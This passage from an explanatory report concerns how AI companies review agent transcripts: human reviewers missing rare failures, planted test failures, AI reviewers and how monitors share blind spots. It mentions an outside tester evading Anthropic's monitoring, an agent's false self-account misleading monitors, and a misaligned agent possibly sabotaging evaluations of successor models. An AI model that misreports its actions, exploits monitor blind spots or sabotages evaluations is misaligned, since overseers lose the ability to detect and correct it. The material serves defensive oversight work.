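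People miss rare targets partly through haste and partly because they want more evidence before they answer "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from other objects, but it made them much more inclined to answer "absent", with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. There was no sign that this shift was smaller in professionals than in novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

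Most of those experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of pictures, while serious AI failures are far rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that each tenfold drop in a target's frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the game that supplied the data, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If reviewers recognised only 27% of severe failures, ruling out a failure rate of 0.02% would require reading about 55,000 randomly chosen outputs instead of 15,000.

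This is a problem for the sampling designs in the last two sections, because reviewers are likely to miss the largest share of failures in the sample meant to reveal what the detector missed. In the example of 100,000 outputs, 70% of the highest-scoring group are failures, so people who read from the top have good reason to stay alert. In a random sample of the low-scoring group, only one output in 5,000 is a failure.

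A team could mix the random sample with high-scoring outputs, so that reviewers see failures regularly and don't know which group an output came from. But this may not help reviewers much in recognising the rarest kinds of failure. Players of the game did badly on the rarest items even though they regularly found more common ones.

These experiments all used pictures, and reading transcripts could produce the opposite error. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting tasks in which people judged borderline cases without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include cases they would earlier have left out. Transcript reviewers also judge many borderline cases and seldom get feedback. As real failures become rarer, reviewers might start to report trivial oddities as failures, and the failure rate would appear to stay level. A team can check for this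 by having reviewers rejudge the same old transcripts every few months.

### Should reviewers see the score?

A low score gives a reviewer reason to expect nothing, and expectations seem to drive much of the low-prevalence effect. Before each set of pictures, Fleck and Mitroff showed participants a notice saying whether tools would be common or rare, and they also warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. Participants still missed 31% of the rarest tools when they couldn't correct their answers. The notices were accurate, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of seeing so few tools. Caruso and colleagues name AI cues among the influences on the low-prevalence effect, but their analysis doesn't measure how strong their influence is.

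The case for hiding the detector's score from reviewers is clearest in an elusion test. As with the benchmark scanners described earlier, a reviewer who sees a low score may skim the transcript and miss the same failure the detector missed, which would make a poor detector look accurate.

In ordinary triage, hiding an accurate score deprives reviewers of evidence, and a monitor that points to message 25 of a long transcript saves them a lot of reading. Reviewers could record a first verdict without seeing the score, then read the score and the monitor's explanation, and look again if their verdict and the score disagree.

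A team can also measure the effect on its own reviewers, for example by planting 200 known failures with low scores and showing the score for a random half of them. If reviewers catch about 80% without the score, the test could detect a drop of about 11 percentage points or more. Detecting a smaller drop would take more planted failures.

### Planted failures

Airports have used seeded tests for years. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, and the screener is told straight afterwards that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports use the images to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few of the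 images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Seeds can improve attention as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, students found 68% of the targets without seeds and 76% when the researchers scattered extra targets through the task. Eye tracking showed that students given seeds looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often in the seeds, but didn't inspect more letters.

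The benefit depends on which failures the seeds show. When every seed contained a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. If an AI company's seeds all show an agent sabotaging safety research, its reviewers may get better at spotting sabotage but still overlook an agent that deletes files by mistake. The seeds should include many kinds of failure, and the team should treat a good result as evidence only about those kinds.

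Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every picture whether they were right strengthened the low-prevalence effect, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Airport screeners instead get feedback on the fictional threats, which reminds them that threats do appear. A review team can do the same by giving reviewers feedback only on the seeds.

If seeds are easier to recognise than real failures, the results overstate how well reviewers catch real failures. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. After adjusting for how the images were chosen, the team found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.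 Screeners may learn to spot the projections instead of the weapons. Screeners at this airport missed only 12% of the projected threats, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among baggage screeners as high as 95%. The figures come from different tests, but a good score on seeds doesn't guarantee a good record on other threats.

An AI developer could make more realistic seeds by changing a few steps in real, harmless transcripts. In the transcript of a routine clean-up, for example, it could change one command and its result so that the agent deletes live data. The developer also needs many seeds. If reviewers see 50 transcripts a week and five of them are seeds, it takes 12 weeks to collect 59 results. If reviewers catch all 59, the developer can be 95% confident that reviewers recognise at least 95% of failures like these.

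Another remedy is to have two people read each transcript. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to a set of scans did not catch more cancers than having two people screen each scan. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of failures, two together miss only 9%. But a team with time for 500 readings could then cover only 250 transcripts. If failures were spread evenly, it would catch about a third fewer than if one person had read each of 500. Double reading makes more sense for a small, dangerous group of transcripts that the team reads in full, or for a sample whose results have to be accurate.

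### How much of the pipeline do companies test?

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with simulated attacks. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed what the two companies had published about monitoring their internal agents and concluded that outsiders can't tell how well the whole process works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a person after later filtering. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept 80% of those, and reviewers recognised 70% of the attacks they read, the company would catch only about 50%.

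GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's statement that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported, since employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI recommends that companies publish

- the share of outputs they monitor in each kind of deployment
- the share of simulated attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

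It adds that the simulated attacks must resemble real ones, or the second and third figures mean little.

The companies have disclosed part of this. Anthropic publishes its sampling rates for each kind of internal traffic, though not yet for the coverage it added in late August, and OpenAI has published the share of coding traffic that it monitors. Both have also published some information about delays. Anthropic's closest result to the second figure comes from the April exercise, in which four of five simulated attacks reached researchers. In August it acknowledged that it had not extensively tested the later steps. Neither company appears to have published the share that reviewers escalate.

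Outside testers can fill some of the gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Such a test finds ways to evade a monitor, but it doesn't measure how often failures get past it in normal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outside assessors working inside a company should also examine the company's review filters, which flags the company escalates, and how fast it escalates them. It warns that the findings can quickly go out of date because companies keep changing their monitors. Seeded tests take little enough effort to repeat after every change.

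### Could AI read everything?

Sampling would matter much less if AI reviewers could read every transcript carefully. AI companies have a strong incentive to try. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

AI review on this scale is already practical for some purposes. In its search for break-ins, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. Human review at 50 transcripts a week would have taken about 3,500 years. An AI reviewer that judges each transcript in a separate session also can't become less alert after thousands of harmless ones, as a person can.

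Cost depends on how thorough the reading is. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (2026), Rieger, Shah and colleagues paid about half a cent per security alert to have GPT-4o assess it. At that price, 100 million alerts would cost $500,000, but a transcript can be far longer than an alert. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent about $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis of a single incident at OpenAI, covering about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries.

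Rieger and colleagues also tested how well language models rank alerts. They gave eight models 178 alerts from a simulated company network and asked whether each was a real threat and how urgent it was. People had labelled 30 of the alerts as high or critical priority. GPT-4o gave one of those two labels to 78 alerts, but only 21 of them were among the 30, so it missed nine. An analyst who picked at random from those 78 would have had a 27% chance of opening an urgent alert, compared with 17% when picking from all 178. GPT-4.1 missed 16.

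The models did better at recognising real threats. GPT-4o caught 94% of them, although it also flagged more than 70% of the harmless alerts. A simple statistical classifier had the best overall result on this task, but it had the advantage of training on labelled alerts from the same network.

This study is weak evidence about the best AI reviewers of late 2026. Most of the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025, and each got only a short instruction and saw one alert at a time, without the events around it. Like the guns in trays, the test alerts also had giveaways, such as a network called "soclab.internal". Current models are much more capable and could do far better with more context. But the study is still a warning that a model can be good at detecting threats and poor at deciding which ones matter most.

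Even a reviewer that is right about 98% of transcripts makes two million errors in 100 million. Suppose 1,000 of those transcripts are real failures. The reviewer flags 980 of them, along with almost two million harmless transcripts. People who read 50 random flags a week would find a real failure about once every nine months, so someone or something has to rank the flags again.

A second AI reviewer could check the first one's flags, a third could check the flags that remain, and so on. The table shows the results for two cases in which each reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. In the first case their errors are independent, and in the second, every later reviewer also accepts 5% of the first reviewer's false alarms.

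| AI readings | Real failures still flagged | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, some errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 960 | 40,000 | 138,000 |
| 3 | 941 | 800 | 101,000 |
| 4 | 922 | 16 | 100,000 |

If errors are independent between readings, four readings remove nearly all of the false alarms and lose only 78 of the 1,000 failures. But when a small share of the errors is shared across readings, about 100,000 false alarms remain however many times AI reads them.

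The 2% false-alarm rate is only an illustration, and some monitors have a lower one. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in 1,000, so their false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.2%. But a monitor can achieve a low rate by missing more failures. And even if AI removed every false alarm, reviewers who can read 50 transcripts a week would still have to choose among more than 900 real failures, which requires ranking them by severity.

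### When the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistake

Shared errors are most dangerous when they hide a failure. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of failures, and the team investigates anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, 4% of failures get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses are failures that neither can detect, and the rest are independent, about 11% get past both. If they always miss the same failures, the second reviewer catches none that the first missed.

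AI reviewers may make the same mistakes for several reasons. They may be versions of one model, as Anthropic's two monitors are, or they may have learned from similar data. They also read the same transcript, so an agent's false account of its own actions can mislead them all, as Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent helping to develop new AI systems could sabotage the evaluations meant to show whether its successors are misaligned.

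Comparing two AI reviewers' verdicts won't reveal failures that fool both, because the verdicts will agree. Using models from different developers may help, but they can still make the same mistakes. A stronger check uses different evidence, such as network logs that show whether an agent reached the internet, regardless of where it said it was running.

People also need to check some of what the AI reviewers pass as safe, as Pinterest does with its language model's labels. But people can't read enough random transcripts to catch very rare errors. If they read 299 random transcripts that the AI reviewers had cleared and found no failures, up to 1% of all cleared transcripts could still be failures, or about a million in 100 million. To learn more from the same amount of reading, a team can sample mainly from agents that could do serious harm, and plant failures to test whether the AI reviewers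 find them.
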